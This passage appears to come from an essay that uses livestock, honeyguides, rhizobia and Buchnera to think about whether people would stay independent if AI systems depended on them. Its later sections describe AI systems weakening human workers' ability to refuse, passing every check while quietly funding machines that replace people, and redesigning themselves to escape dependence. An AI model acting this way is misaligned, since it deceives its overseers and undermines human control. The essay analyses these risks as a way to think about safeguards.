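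### Livestock and honeyguides

Being needed by a stronger species can also keep a species alive while giving its members bad lives. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out in 1627, but there are now more than a billion cattle. Farmers keep more than 20 billion chickens at any time and kill most of those raised for meat at a few weeks old. People depend on chickens in the sense that they would lose a lot if chickens disappeared, but a chicken can't withhold anything. The farmer decides when it breeds and what it eats, and breeders have changed its body to suit people. Domestic silk moths, also bred by people, have lost the ability to fly.

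The greater honeyguide, an African bird, has a better arrangement with people. It leads them to wild bees' nests, they open the nests and take the honey, and the bird eats the wax. Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues (2016) tested a call that honey hunters in Mozambique use to attract the birds. The chance of finding a nest was 54 per cent with the call and 16 per cent with other sounds. Nobody owns the honeyguide or controls its breeding, and it can fly away from hunters who leave it nothing. It is much weaker than its human partners but keeps its independence because they need help that it can withhold.

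People could be useful to AI systems in either way. The difference would be whether people could refuse to work, live without the AI systems' help, and decide for themselves whether to have children. An AI system that needed human labour would have a reason to weaken these abilities, since a worker who can't refuse is cheaper than one who can. Farmers did much the same when they bred animals to be easier to handle. People would therefore need some protection for their independence as well as for their usefulness.

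Naturalists have reported that honeyguides lead people to bees' nests less often in places where people have started buying sugar. The birds are no worse off for being ignored, because they can feed without human help. People ignored by AI would be as secure as the birds only if they had kept the land, energy and skills to live without it.

### Partners that can redesign themselves

The biological methods most likely to carry over to AI are those that depend on results. Rhizobia go through many generations while one soybean plant grows, so they ought to evolve new ways of cheating faster than the plant can adapt. The partnership lasts anyway, partly because the plant responds to how much nitrogen it receives, which is hard to fake, and so doesn't have to recognise each trick. People who couldn't follow an AI system's reasoning could likewise reward it only for results they could check, such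 as whether a power station kept running. This would not help with work whose results appear late or are hard to judge, such as advice on foreign policy.

Rhizobia also can't plan. A mutation that made them less dependent on soybeans would spread only if it helped them immediately. But an AI system could supply everything people asked for, pass every check, and spend its earnings on machines that would replace those people in 20 years. This wouldn't trigger any sanction based on present performance, because the system would be performing well. Countries can plan like this too. Ukraine reduced its dependence on Russia, but that took decades, and it still needed suppliers.

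Evolution also makes some dependence very hard to undo. The bacterium *Buchnera*, which has lived in aphids for well over 100 million years, has lost most of its free-living ancestors' genes and can no longer survive outside an aphid. It has no way to get those genes back on purpose. AI systems depend on people because they lack certain skills and machines, but people are already working to supply both, and AI systems could speed this up by helping to redesign themselves. Even if self-sufficient AI took 50 years to arrive, as in Lee's median forecast, AI systems would have depended on people for less than a millionth as long as *Buchnera* has lived in aphids.
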